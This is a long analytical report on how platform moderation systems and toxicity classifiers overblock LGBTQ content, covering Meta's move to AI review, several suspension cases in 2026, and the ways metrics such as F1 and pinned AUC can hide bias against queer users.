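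*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed for at least 90% automation for some categories of violation by the end of the year.

Meta says that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. If these figures are right, the systems are a real improvement, because a system can't achieve both just by becoming stricter or more lenient. But these averages are weak evidence of how the systems handle a small category such as reclaimed slurs. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 20 of which involve reclaimed slurs. An AI system that makes 870 mistakes has improved by 13%, even if 40 of those mistakes involve reclaimed slurs.

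According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. Those moderators include people like the two who rejected the Argentine poem, so the model may learn to ignore the exception. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. This would catch the problem if the test included enough reclaimed slurs, but Meta hasn't said whether it does.

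Employees have been less positive. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews that staff gave to the *Guardian* in November. They said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some of the remaining teams had only half or two thirds of their former staff, which made mistakes harder to fix. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and pointed to its test results and users' right to appeal.

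The employees were anonymous and had seen colleagues lose their jobs to these systems, so they may not be neutral. Their complaint about languages fits the Board's cases, but all seven LGBTQ posts described above date from before the March announcement, so they show only how the old system performed. Humans made at least some of the bad decisions about those posts. No public evidence shows whether the new systems handle reclaimed slurs better or worse than the moderators they replace.

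### How common are these removals?

Seven posts over four years can't show how often moderators apply the exception correctly. They reached the Board because the users who posted them persisted through Meta's appeals and the Board then chose their cases. Five of the seven also come from summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so those five were certain to show errors. The cases do show how the exception fails, and that it failed in several languages and in 2021, 2022 and 2025.

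Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the overall precision of the company's enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta gives the figure it prefers, which is that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of what Meta acted on, while the second is a share of the hundreds of billions of items people posted, nearly all of which were never at risk of removal.

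To estimate precision, Meta's staff label a sample of the posts it has acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may check a post, with a third to break ties. Meta doesn't describe what they see, but if they work from the same literal guidance as the moderators, or see only one of a post's eight images, they will mark some wrongful removals as correct.

For hateful conduct, Meta reports prevalence, the number of items it acted on, the share it found before anyone reported them, and the numbers of appeals and restored posts. It does not report an error rate. The number of restored posts is a poor substitute because many people never appeal and, as with the poem, a reviewer can uphold a bad decision.

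Meta does not publish a breakdown of errors by language or by the group concerned. It samples posts in several languages to calculate precision, so it should be able to publish at least a rough comparison between the larger languages. It told the Board in 2022 that measuring accuracy on the exceptions was difficult because it had no easily identifiable sample of posts that fell under them. The Board thought Meta could overcome this. Meta could, for example, sample removed posts that contain a listed slur and have people from the group in question read them in full.

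### Recommendations Meta has not carried out

Several of the Board's recommendations would address these gaps. The table gives the last status that the Board or Meta reported for each. These statuses date from different times, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) announces a newer progress report, so some may have changed.

| What the Board recommended | Where | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
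| Publish accuracy audits for hateful conduct that allow comparison between languages or regions | *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024) | In progress, with no data by June 2026 |
| Give priority for human review to appeals based on an exception | *"Two Buttons" Meme* (2021) | Meta is assessing whether this is feasible |
| Let users indicate an exception when they appeal | *"Two Buttons" Meme* (2021) | Partly done, but Meta hasn't told the Board in which markets and languages |
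| Test moderation tools whenever a type of post is new or changes | *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* | Meta says it already does this, but has published nothing to demonstrate it |
| Publish rates of both wrongful removals and violations left up, as part of reporting on cross-check | Opinion on cross-check | Meta was still validating the data at the end of 2025 |
| List the exceptions that apply in each section of the rules | *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* | Meta was assessing whether this is feasible at the end of 2025 |
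| Name LGBTQ people in dangerous countries as an example of a group that users must not "out" | *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* | Meta was drafting a partial change at the end of 2025 |
| Translate moderators' guidance into Arabic | *Reclaiming Arabic Words* (2022) | No further action, according to *Heritage of Pride* |
| Let users apply for protection against mistaken removals | Opinion on cross-check | Meta declined |

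The recommendation on outing is the only one in the table that is purely about underblocking. It concerns posts that reveal someone's sexuality where this could get them arrested or attacked. Meta says it already removes posts that expose members of at-risk groups and intends to explain this better in its public rules. The Board also asked Meta to let moderators see every image in a carousel, but did not report in either of its 2026 decisions whether Meta has done so.

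Across all subjects, 73 recommendations were still in progress in May 2026, some since 2023. Meta describes the same record more favorably, saying it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered.

The missing audits matter most for reclaimed slurs. When the Board asked for them in 2024, Meta first agreed to share the accuracy data confidentially. In 2025 it postponed the assessment until its teams had finished moving from proactive detection to user reports. In 2026 it began replacing the reviewers with AI and reported a first version of a new system for measuring accuracy, saying data would follow "as the new system matures". Unless Meta kept accuracy figures for its human reviewers in each language and eventually publishes them, nobody outside the company will be able to check whether AI wrongly removes reclaimed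 slurs more or less often than they did.

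## LGBTQ content treated as sexual content

Platforms also remove LGBTQ content under their rules on sexual content, which are separate from their rules on hate speech. Most platforms ban pornography and sexual solicitation, and hide milder sexual material from children. A filter that enforces these rules overblocks when it treats a queer word, body or venue as inherently sexual. An exception for reclaimed slurs would not help, because the filter can hide a post that contains no slur, regardless of who wrote it.

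The two kinds of rule can still affect the same post or account. Users reported the Arabic post about reclaimed slurs under both, and violations of different rules can count against one account. Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) describes an Instagram account that Meta permanently disabled after its posts broke four sets of rules, including those on hateful conduct and adult nudity. The account threatened women journalists, aimed anti-gay slurs at politicians and depicted them in a sexual act, so in this case the rule on sexual content helped to remove anti-gay abuse. But a drag performer could presumably lose an account in much the same way, with one violation for a reclaimed slur and another for a revealing costume.

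### YouTube's Restricted Mode

Restricted Mode is an optional YouTube setting that hides videos the company's software classifies as mature. According to YouTube's *A Message on Pride and LGBTQ Initiatives*, the company designed it for public institutions such as schools and libraries. In March 2017, creators discovered that it was hiding LGBTQ videos suitable for children.

YouTube at first defended Restricted Mode, saying that LGBTQ videos were available in it but that those on "more sensitive issues" might not be. It also regretted "any confusion", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *YouTube responds after 'insidious' Restricted Mode hides LGBTQ+ videos*. Within days, the company conceded that the feature "isn't working the way it should", as Tubefilter's *YouTube Apologizes For Restricted LGBTQ Videos* (2017) reports. It gave four examples of wrongly hidden videos, including "Coming Out To Grandma"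 and "Woman interrupted during BBC interview". The second seems to have had nothing to do with LGBTQ people, so the filter was evidently making other mistakes too.

A month later, YouTube's *An update on Restricted Mode* (2017) announced that engineers had fixed a fault in the filter. The fix made 12 million more videos available in the mode, "including hundreds of thousands featuring LGBTQ+ content". The company also added a form for reporting videos that the filter wrongly hid.

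"Hundreds of thousands" of the 12 million wrongly hidden videos is between about 2% and 8%. Whether the fault affected LGBTQ videos more than others depends on how common they are on YouTube. If they made up 1% of all videos, they were at least twice as common among the wrongly hidden ones, but if they made up 5%, the fault may not have affected them disproportionately. The number of released videos doesn't show how many mature ones the corrected filter let through.

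### Instagram's hidden hashtags

In January 2025, User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported that Instagram was hiding posts tagged #gay, #lesbian, #trans, #nonbinary, #bisexualpride and dozens of similar terms from anyone who had its sensitive-content filter turned on, as teenagers do by default. When teenagers searched for one of the terms, they saw a blank page and a prompt to read about Instagram's restrictions on sensitive content.

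Meta lifted the restrictions after User Mag asked about them. A spokesperson said the company had "mistakenly restricted" the terms and that its policies do not treat LGBTQ+ terms as sensitive. This is an unusually clear case of overblocking because Meta agrees that its own policies allowed the terms.

Meta said it was investigating when the error began. The error may have arisen because people who post pornography also use tags such as #lesbian, and software trained on their posts could learn to associate the word with sex. Many of the "lesbian" pages that the C4 blocklist removed were sexual. This would explain #lesbian better than #nonbinary or #bisexualpride, which a person may have added to a list without much thought.

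User Mag also says that posts featuring straight couples, including romantic posts, flourished during the same period. That would be the most important evidence of bias, but the article describes no test of the claim, such as searching for #straight or #boyfriend from a teenager's account.

### Suspended accounts in 2026

In 2026, many of the complaints were about suspensions of whole accounts, which cut businesses off from all their followers. Marty Sokol's Los Angeles venue, Club Cobra, lost its Instagram page on New Year's Day, and by June Meta had also suspended the accounts of a second club he owns and about a dozen staff and promoters. Another Los Angeles venue, Catch One, estimated that ticket sales had fallen by up to 80% while it couldn't promote events as usual. Both cases appear in Wells's *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (2026).

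In late September, *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine* (Jimenez Larios, 2026) described the same problem among leather bars, kink clubs and queer nonprofits in San Francisco's South of Market neighbourhood. These groups were preparing for the Folsom Street Fair, which was expected to draw more than 200,000 people and is one of the bars' busiest weekends. Some suspended pages had come back within a day and others after a public outcry, while some never returned.

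Most of the numbers come from Repro Uncensored, a nonprofit that records online censorship and helps people recover accounts. DNA Magazine's *Sydney Sauna Lost Its Instagram… So Did 100 Other LGBTQIA+ Accounts* reports that the group counted more than 100 suspended LGBTQ and sexual-health accounts on Instagram in April. Women's Agenda's *Meta’s crackdown on Australian LGBTQ+ accounts* puts the group's count for the year so far at nearly 400 incidents, almost double the number for 2025. In late November, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited the group's count of over fifty LGBTQ accounts in a single week. The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026) reported that GLAAD had just launched a petition with Repro Uncensored and the activist group All Out.

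These are counts of known cases, so they may rise partly because more people have heard of Repro Uncensored. The total of nearly 400 also includes reproductive-health organisations, some of which have no particular connection with LGBTQ people.

### The reasons Meta gave

Some account holders did learn which rule they had supposedly broken. In July, Instagram suspended the account of the Stud, San Francisco's oldest gay bar. Its owners told Mission Local that the cause was a months-old post about a past party. According to Metro Weekly (2026), the party was for trans people, and someone had been reporting such posts as human trafficking. The bar's first appeal failed, but Instagram restored the account that weekend.

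In the same week, Instagram suspended the account of San Francisco's Leather and LGBTQ Cultural District over a photo of two shirtless people in puppy masks. Instagram's notice said the photo "may show sexual activity". The district's director told a newspaper that nobody familiar with sexual activity would think the photo showed it.

Facebook suspended a page called Gay Pride that month because its owner had shared an advertisement for PrEP, medication that prevents HIV. *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue's Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the picture showed muscular men in Speedos but no nudity, and that the owner had just seen the advertisement on Facebook. Facebook still removed his post under its rules on nudity and promoting sexual activity. A year earlier, EDGE Media Network's *Meta's Instagram needs to stop flagging queer content* complained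 that Instagram had told some creators that showing a bare bottom amounted to soliciting sex.

Other suspensions had no obvious connection with sex. Star Observer's *More Australian LGBTQIA+ Social Media Accounts Shut Down By Meta* reports that the explanations given to five Australian venues included drugs, guns and "human exploitation". Anthem Orlando, a Florida nightclub, lost its account two days after the city's Pride weekend. Its owner said in The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026) that the notice did not name a post or a policy. Not every suspension of a gay bar can therefore be attributed to sexual-content rules.

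Meta denies treating groups differently and says the same rules apply to everyone, according to GCN's *Meta faces backlash over increased censorship of LGBTQ+ content* (2026). The Advocate reports that Meta also responded to a list of 51 accounts that Repro Uncensored published in the spring, saying that most were active again and three did not exist. Meta acknowledged suspending some accounts by mistake in the past but defended removing Bellesa Boutique, a sexual-wellness account with more than 700,000 followers, saying the account had broken its solicitation rules more than three times.

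The three nonexistent accounts are a reason to treat the campaigners' lists with some caution. But restoring most of the others does little to rebut the complaint. If Meta restored them because they had broken no rules, it was wrong to suspend them. Meta may also have restored a few merely to end the bad publicity. The two Los Angeles clubs got their pages back after the *Los Angeles Times* contacted Meta, which did not tell the newspaper why it had suspended them.

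### What caused the suspensions?

Many of the owners blame false reports. The Stud's representatives say that harassers report LGBTQ venues "for fun", and All Out's petition *Hey Meta* alleges coordinated mass reporting by anti-LGBTQ groups. This is plausible because trolls had repeatedly reported the account behind the Arabic post. But a false report can explain only why Meta looked at a post, because Meta's software or staff still had to decide that a party for trans people was human trafficking and then reject the appeal.

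Others blame AI. Barmann (2026), in *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram*, suggests that a biased system, probably run by AI, suspended Beaux's third account. Meta announced in March that AI would take over much of its enforcement, which fits the timing of the increase in complaints, but some groups lost their accounts earlier. Club Cobra lost its page two months before the announcement. The Exiles, a San Francisco organisation that teaches consent and queer history to people interested in BDSM, lost its account in 2025, and the city's Trans March temporarily lost its account after its 2024 event.

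Some of these accounts may also have broken the rules. Leather bars post more photos of bare skin than most restaurants. Sydney Sauna, which lost its Instagram account in 2026, says it is a licensed venue for consenting adults and never used the platform to solicit anything harmful or illegal. But men go to gay saunas to meet other men for sex, so an honest advertisement for one might violate a ban on sexual solicitation even though the business is legal. Whether Meta was right to suspend the account depends on posts the public can no longer see.

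Suspension is the most visible penalty, but according to Maxwell, Meta also allows itself to limit the reach of content that doesn't violate its rules on sexual material. The counts above wouldn't include a bar that only lost reach.

### Surveys and a community audit

For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) asked queer people with technical knowledge how such errors arise. They ran a 90-minute workshop for 16 people at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference, and divided them into four groups, each with a different hypothetical system to examine. One group of four people spent half an hour on a model that removes images it classifies as "sexually explicit". The group sorted the possible harms with a scheme that researchers had developed for risks to children online.

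The group thought the most consequential decision was how to define "sexually explicit", which happens before anyone trains the model. If the definition treats trans bodies or drag costumes as more sexual than other bodies and clothes, a filter that follows it perfectly will still remove content showing them. This would not fit this report's definition of overblocking, because the bias would be in the rule. The participants also pointed out that creators who can't see the definition start to censor themselves, and counts of removals would not include the content they hold back.

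The workshop is weak evidence that real filters have these faults. The participants did not test a real filter, and their scenario description already mentioned "documented disparities affecting queer creators and bodies". Pranav and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their worksheets may have led different groups to similar answers.

They cite earlier research for the disparities themselves, including a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues that covered removals among transgender users, and a study of drag queens' tweets by Dias Oliva and colleagues. The tweet study provides no evidence about sexual images. The survey is more relevant because it can reveal removals that platforms never disclose. However, users know only the reason the platform gave them, if any, and they may consider a removal unfair even when it followed the rules. Researchers would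 have to check the posts to turn users' answers into a false-positive rate.

### The case for strict rules

Platforms have good reasons to be strict about sexual content. Schools need to keep pornography out of the classroom, and many parents want the same at home. Advertisers generally don't want to appear beside it. LGBTQ teenagers, like other teenagers, need protection from adults who solicit them. Even the Stud's side told reporters that it supports Meta in protecting children from sexualised images.

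Politicians also demand strict filtering. User Mag, which is hostile to the restrictions, says Meta introduced them for teenagers under growing pressure from lawmakers. Pranav and colleagues trace part of the growth in filters for explicit images to the US PROTECT Our Children Act of 2008.

Some harms are so serious that missing one case is much worse than raising many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of a million event posts advertise human trafficking, and a filter catches 9 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless posts. It will flag about 1,000 harmless posts, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. This may be acceptable if a competent person reviews each flagged post before the platform acts on it, but it is much harder to justify if a flag alone can close a bar's account on the weekend when it makes most of its money.

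These arguments support strict rules about sex, but not hiding the word "nonbinary", which isn't sexual. A platform may be strict about sex and also lax about abuse, because the two fall under different rules. Assigned Media complains that Meta suspends LGBTQ accounts while leaving up neo-Nazi ones that users have reported, though it gives no figures.

### Does Meta treat straight content the same way?

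A filter can be too strict without being biased against anyone. A test for bias would compare similar posts, such as a gay bar's ad for an underwear party and a straight club's ad for a bikini contest. If the rules allow both ads and the filter removes both, it is overblocking everyone. If the rules forbid both and the filter removes only the gay bar's ad, that removal is correct, but the filter is still biased because it left the straight club's ad up.

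The reports from 2026 don't compare how often gay and straight venues lose their accounts. Repro Uncensored mainly records cases involving LGBTQ people and sexual health, so its figures can't show the rate for straight venues. If Meta suspended 50 out of 10,000 gay venues and 500 out of 100,000 straight ones, the rate would be 0.5% for both, but a list of the 50 gay venues would look just as alarming as if Meta suspended gay venues at a higher rate.

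The PrEP advertisement is the closest thing to a controlled test, since the owner of the Gay Pride page says he shared the same advertisement that Facebook had shown him. The difference in treatment shows that Facebook was inconsistent. It doesn't show that Facebook would have treated a picture of straight couples in swimwear any better, because the picture showed the same men both times.

Proebsting and colleagues tested plot summaries that allow a comparison between text about LGBTQ people and text about straight people. The services differed in which group's summaries they flagged more, and not all the flags were for sexual content.

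Outsiders could test an image classifier the way Hartmann and colleagues tested text filters, by changing only one detail. They might submit a picture of a man and a woman kissing, then one of two men in the same pose, clothes and room, and compare the scores. Pictures are harder to match than sentences. For example, if everyone is shirtless, replacing the woman with a man also removes a bare female breast from the picture, which many rules treat as nudity.

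Testing a whole platform is harder still. When The Markup (2024) investigated whether Instagram was secretly hiding users' posts, its reporters had to imitate ordinary users by hand with nearly 100 accounts because Meta limits large-scale testing. They found that Instagram heavily demoted nongraphic images of war and hid comments without telling anyone. They did not study LGBTQ content, but the same method would work for pairs of posts from gay and straight venues.

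## How the choice of measure hides the harm

Anyone who tests a filter has to reduce thousands of decisions to a few numbers. A badly chosen measure can make a filter that fails queer users look good, or make two very different filters look alike.

### Averages

Suppose a platform's users write 100,000 harmless posts, 2,000 of them about LGBTQ people. The filter wrongly flags 20% of those 2,000 and 3% of the other 98,000. That is 400 + 2,940 = 3,340 posts, an overall false-positive rate of 3.34%. The overall rate would fall only to 3% if engineers cut the rate for posts about LGBTQ people to 3%, and would rise only to 4.94% if the filter flagged all 2,000 of them.

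A share of 2% is realistic. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowdworkers label the identities mentioned in 450,000 online comments. About 2.4% of the comments mentioned gay or lesbian people, even though the researchers had selected some comments for being likely to mention an identity.

When Dixon and colleagues rebalanced their training data, the gaps in false-positive rates between identity terms shrank by more than a quarter. The classifier's AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, so someone who saw only the AUC would conclude that the rebalancing had achieved nothing.

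The researchers' measure sums each term's gap from the overall rate but ignores the direction of the gap, so a term that the filter treats too leniently adds as much to the total as one it treats too harshly. The total is also hard to interpret. It fell from 74.13 to 52.94, but about 50 terms contributing at most 1 each can total only about 50, so the sum presumably covers all ten versions of the model that the researchers trained. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 11.

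### F1 and the base rate

A filter's F1 score depends partly on the share of harmful items in the test set. Dorn and colleagues report each model's precision, recall and F1 on the 464 texts in QueerReclaimLex whose wording implies an in-group author. They don't give false-positive rates or say how many of the texts were harmful, so the counts below are reconstructed from their rounded figures.

Every recall they report for these texts is a multiple of one fifteenth, rounded to two decimals. For example, 0.33 is 5/15, 0.47 is 7/15 and 0.93 is 14/15. The number of harmful texts must therefore be a multiple of 15. It can't be 30 or more. Even with 30, GPT-3.5 would have caught 28 harmful texts at a precision of no more than 0.055, so it would have flagged at least 509 texts, and there are only 464. That leaves 15 harmful texts and 449 harmless ones.

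Given only the text, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.05:

- It caught 14 of the 15 harmful texts.
- It flagged about 14 ÷ 0.05 = 280 texts in total.
- About 280 − 14 = 266 of these were harmless, and 266 ÷ 449 = 59%.

A published precision of 0.05 could be rounded from anything between 0.045 and 0.055, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 54% to 66%. The published F1 of 0.10 narrows that range to 54% to 59%. For Perspective, with a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.47, the same steps give a false-positive rate of about 18%, or 18% to 19% allowing for rounding.

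| Model | F1 | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.08 | 6 of 15 | 43–48% |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 8 of 15 | 18–19% |
| GPT-3.5, text only | 0.10 | 1 of 15 | 54–59% |
| LLaMA 2, text only | 0.11 | 2 of 15 | 44–49% |
| Mistral, text only | 0.15 | 4 of 15 | 27–28% |
| LLaMA 2, with identity and examples | 0.23 | 4 of 15 | 15–16% |
| Mistral, with identity and examples | 0.24 | 10 of 15 | 5% |

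(GPT-3.5's published figures with identity and examples are inconsistent with one another, so the table omits them.)

GPT-3.5 and Perspective have similarly poor F1 scores, but GPT-3.5 flags three times as many harmless texts as Perspective, which misses more than half of the harmful ones. The last two rows also have almost the same F1, but Mistral flags almost no harmless texts and misses two thirds of the harmful ones. A moderator would want to know about these differences before choosing a filter.

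The F1 scores are so low mainly because only 3% of these texts are harmful. In the next table, GPT-3.5's and Perspective's error rates stay fixed at the middle of each range, and only the share of harmful texts changes.

| Share of texts that are harmful | GPT-3.5's F1 | Perspective's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Of the two models, Perspective has the higher F1 score when 3% of the examples are abusive and a much lower score when 50% are, although neither model has changed. When abuse is common, a filter can score well on F1 by flagging nearly everything. When abuse is rare, flagging less can raise the score, which is why ShieldGemma's F1 improved when it became more lenient.

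The base rate also casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Dorn and colleagues found lower F1 scores on these 464 texts than on all in-group texts, and inferred that language models don't make effective use of clues about the author. But 15.5% of all in-group texts were harmful, about five times the share in the subset. If that percentage applies to the texts on which they scored the models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral flagged about 81%, 70% and 38% of all harmless in-group texts when given only the text, well above their rates in the subset. The models therefore flagged harmless texts less often when the wording implied an in-group author, though still far too often. The clues may have influenced the models' output, or the texts with clues may have been milder.

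### Pinned AUC

A company that sells scores doesn't know which thresholds its customers will choose, so it needs a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is one such measure, but Dixon and colleagues showed that it can miss bias. In their invented example, a classifier gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic and harmless alike, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". Within each of the three groups, toxic comments still tend to score higher than harmless ones, so each group has a high AUC of 0.93. Pooling the groups lowers the AUC to 0.79, because harmless "short" comments now score higher than many toxic comments from the other groups. The pooled AUC reveals a problem but doesn't show which group it affects.

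Their solution was pinned AUC, which is calculated on an equal mix of comments containing the term and comments in general. In the example, "short" gets 0.79 and the other two get 0.84, so the group with the problem correctly gets the lowest score.

The same team later published a critique, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which acknowledges that the measure can obscure bias unless testers carefully control how many toxic and harmless items each group has. A small example shows why. Suppose a filter gives these scores:

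| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about gay people | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Other posts | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The filter scores every harmless post about gay people as more toxic than every toxic post about anyone else. If a test set has 100 posts about gay people and 100 about anyone else, and half of each group is toxic, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a toxic post with a harmless one. The filter gets 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them in the wrong order, so the pinned AUC is 0.75. If 80 of the 100 posts about gay people are toxic instead, the filter misorders only 20 × 50 = 1,000 of 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs, and the pinned AUC rises to 0.89. The filter is just as biased as before, but the test set contains fewer harmless posts about gay people for it to get wrong. Pinned AUC therefore makes a filter look better for the groups that people attack most.

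Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC in their 2025 audit and called it the most reliable measure of its kind. They avoided this flaw by balancing their data so that half of each group's texts were hateful.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

Borkan and colleagues replaced the single figure with three, each comparing a set of toxic posts with a set of harmless posts. In the names of these figures, "subgroup" means posts about the group, "background" means all other posts, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

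| Measure | Toxic posts | Harmless posts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The filter confuses abuse of the group with harmless posts about it |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Others | About the group | The filter is likely to overblock posts about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | Others | The filter is likely to miss abuse of the group |

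In the example above, the subgroup and BNSP AUCs are both 1 and the BPSN AUC is 0, whatever the share of toxic posts. These values correctly show that the filter overblocks posts about gay people but ranks abuse of them above harmless posts.

The researchers applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using template sentences. In the first version, "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time.

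A further measure, the average equality gap, can detect a shift in scores too small to affect the AUCs. For harmless sentences, it is the chance that a sentence containing the term scores higher than one from the background, minus 0.5. Zero means no shift, and 0.5 means that sentences with the term always score higher than background ones.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap, version 1 | Gap, version 6 |
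|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Jigsaw had trained the sixth version to reduce this bias, and it largely succeeded as measured by BPSN AUC. But a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time, and the gap had grown for "queer" and "bisexual". Borkan and colleagues point out that such differences in score don't always matter. If harmless sentences with "queer" score 0.3 and other harmless sentences score 0.1, a website that blocks at 0.7 will allow both.

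Some later studies have averaged these measures and so lost much of the detail. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports the mean of each AUC across identity terms. The mean BPSN AUC of Perspective's first version, over the 20 worst terms that Borkan and colleagues list, is 0.93, which gives no hint of the 0.43 for "homosexual". *HateXplain* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, combines the groups with a power mean instead:

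M = ((m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + mₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Each m is one group's AUC, and a negative p gives more weight to the lowest AUCs. With p = −5, the same 20 terms give 0.71, which is a much better warning. But the reader still needs the separate AUCs to see which terms cause the problem.

### A good AUC with a bad threshold

These AUCs depend only on the order of the scores. If a company divided every score by ten, the AUC would stay the same, but a website that blocks at 0.5 would no longer block anything.

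Perspective's results on ToxiGen were a milder case. Its AUC was 82.9%, meaning that it scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one about five times in six. Yet at Hartmann and colleagues' threshold, it missed roughly 2,940 of about 3,900 hateful sentences (75.4%), while flagging only about 47 of a similar number of harmless ones. A website using the same threshold would have let most of this kind of abuse through.

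In its documentation for Perspective, Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out test data. A customer can't work out from those figures how many posts the filter will wrongly block or miss at a threshold of 0.7.

A customer also needs well-calibrated scores to choose a threshold sensibly, meaning that about 80% of the posts scored 0.8 are abusive. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Detecting Anti-LGBTQIA+ User-generated Texts*, tested five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and found notable weaknesses in calibration. They also found that different models did well on different measures.

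### Tests that count one kind of error

A chatbot can get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests by refusing everything, and a filter can get one on a test of only harmless posts by never flagging anything. Both kinds of test are useful, but neither can show that a system is good.

Anigboro and colleagues deliberately chose the second kind, in keeping with what they describe as a freedom-of-speech goal. Their ratio of a group's false-positive rate to the overall rate has another drawback: it can't be very high for a filter that wrongly flags many harmless texts. No group's false-positive rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the overall rate. That limit is 3.3 for a service that wrongly flags 30% of all harmless texts and 50 for one that wrongly flags 2%.

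For example, filter A wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts overall and 4% of those about LGBTQ people, for a ratio of 2. Filter B wrongly flags 40% overall and 44% of those about LGBTQ people, for a ratio of 1.1. Filter B is fairer by this measure, but it wrongly flags posts about LGBTQ people eleven times as often. Filter A's developer could improve its ratio simply by wrongly flagging more posts about everyone else.

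### Labels that hide mistakes

An error rate is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Borkan and colleagues admit that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption doesn't always hold.

Researchers often drop the texts on which annotators disagree. Hartmann and colleagues kept only unanimously labelled texts for their overall tests on Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Dorn and colleagues dropped 88 of the 872 texts they generated from templates and slurs, about a tenth. This is understandable, since a filter can't be marked wrong on a text that has no agreed answer. But filters probably make the most errors on these texts, and moderators on real platforms can't skip them. If a filter errs on 5% of the texts that remain and 50% of the dropped tenth, its error rate over the whole set is 9.5%, nearly twice the published figure.

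A filter that overblocks can look accurate when people outside the community label the test posts. Suppose outsiders label as toxic 60 of 100 harmless posts in which queer people use reclaimed slurs, and a filter flags 70 of the posts, including all of those 60. By the outsiders' labels, the filter has caught all the abuse and wrongly flagged 10 of 40 harmless posts, or 25%, but by the community's standards it has wrongly flagged 70%.

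A more serious problem arises when toxicity is measured with a biased classifier, as when researchers score a language model's output with Perspective. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 10 are abusive and 50 are harmless texts about gay people. The classifier flags all 10 abusive texts and, because of its bias, 10 of the harmless ones, so the model's measured toxicity is 2%. The developer then trains the model until it no longer mentions gay people but still produces 10 abusive texts per 1,000. Measured toxicity falls to 1%, and the developer reports that it has halved.

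This circularity is behind the detoxification results. As the training filter became stricter, "gay" made up a growing share of what Perspective still flagged. Reading a sample of the flagged texts would reveal the mistake, but not what the model had stopped writing about. For that, the developer would also have to count how often the model mentions gay people before and after training.

### Templates and real posts

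Template sentences are the best way to isolate the effect of a word, but they are so easy to classify that they can't show how well a filter works. The toxic templates include sentences such as "I hate all [group]", which are clearly toxic. In the template test, Perspective's first version separated toxic from harmless sentences containing "gay" almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98.

Borkan and colleagues then tested the same model on real comments. Among comments about gay and lesbian people that were under 100 characters long, the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely. Harmless comments about gay people also scored about as high as toxic comments about other subjects. The sixth version did better on these short comments, which Jigsaw had targeted. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers included longer comments, which had shown less bias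 to begin with.

Real comments also include some that a list of identity terms would miss. The crowdworkers could mark a comment about "same-sex marriage" as being about gay people even if it used none of the listed words.

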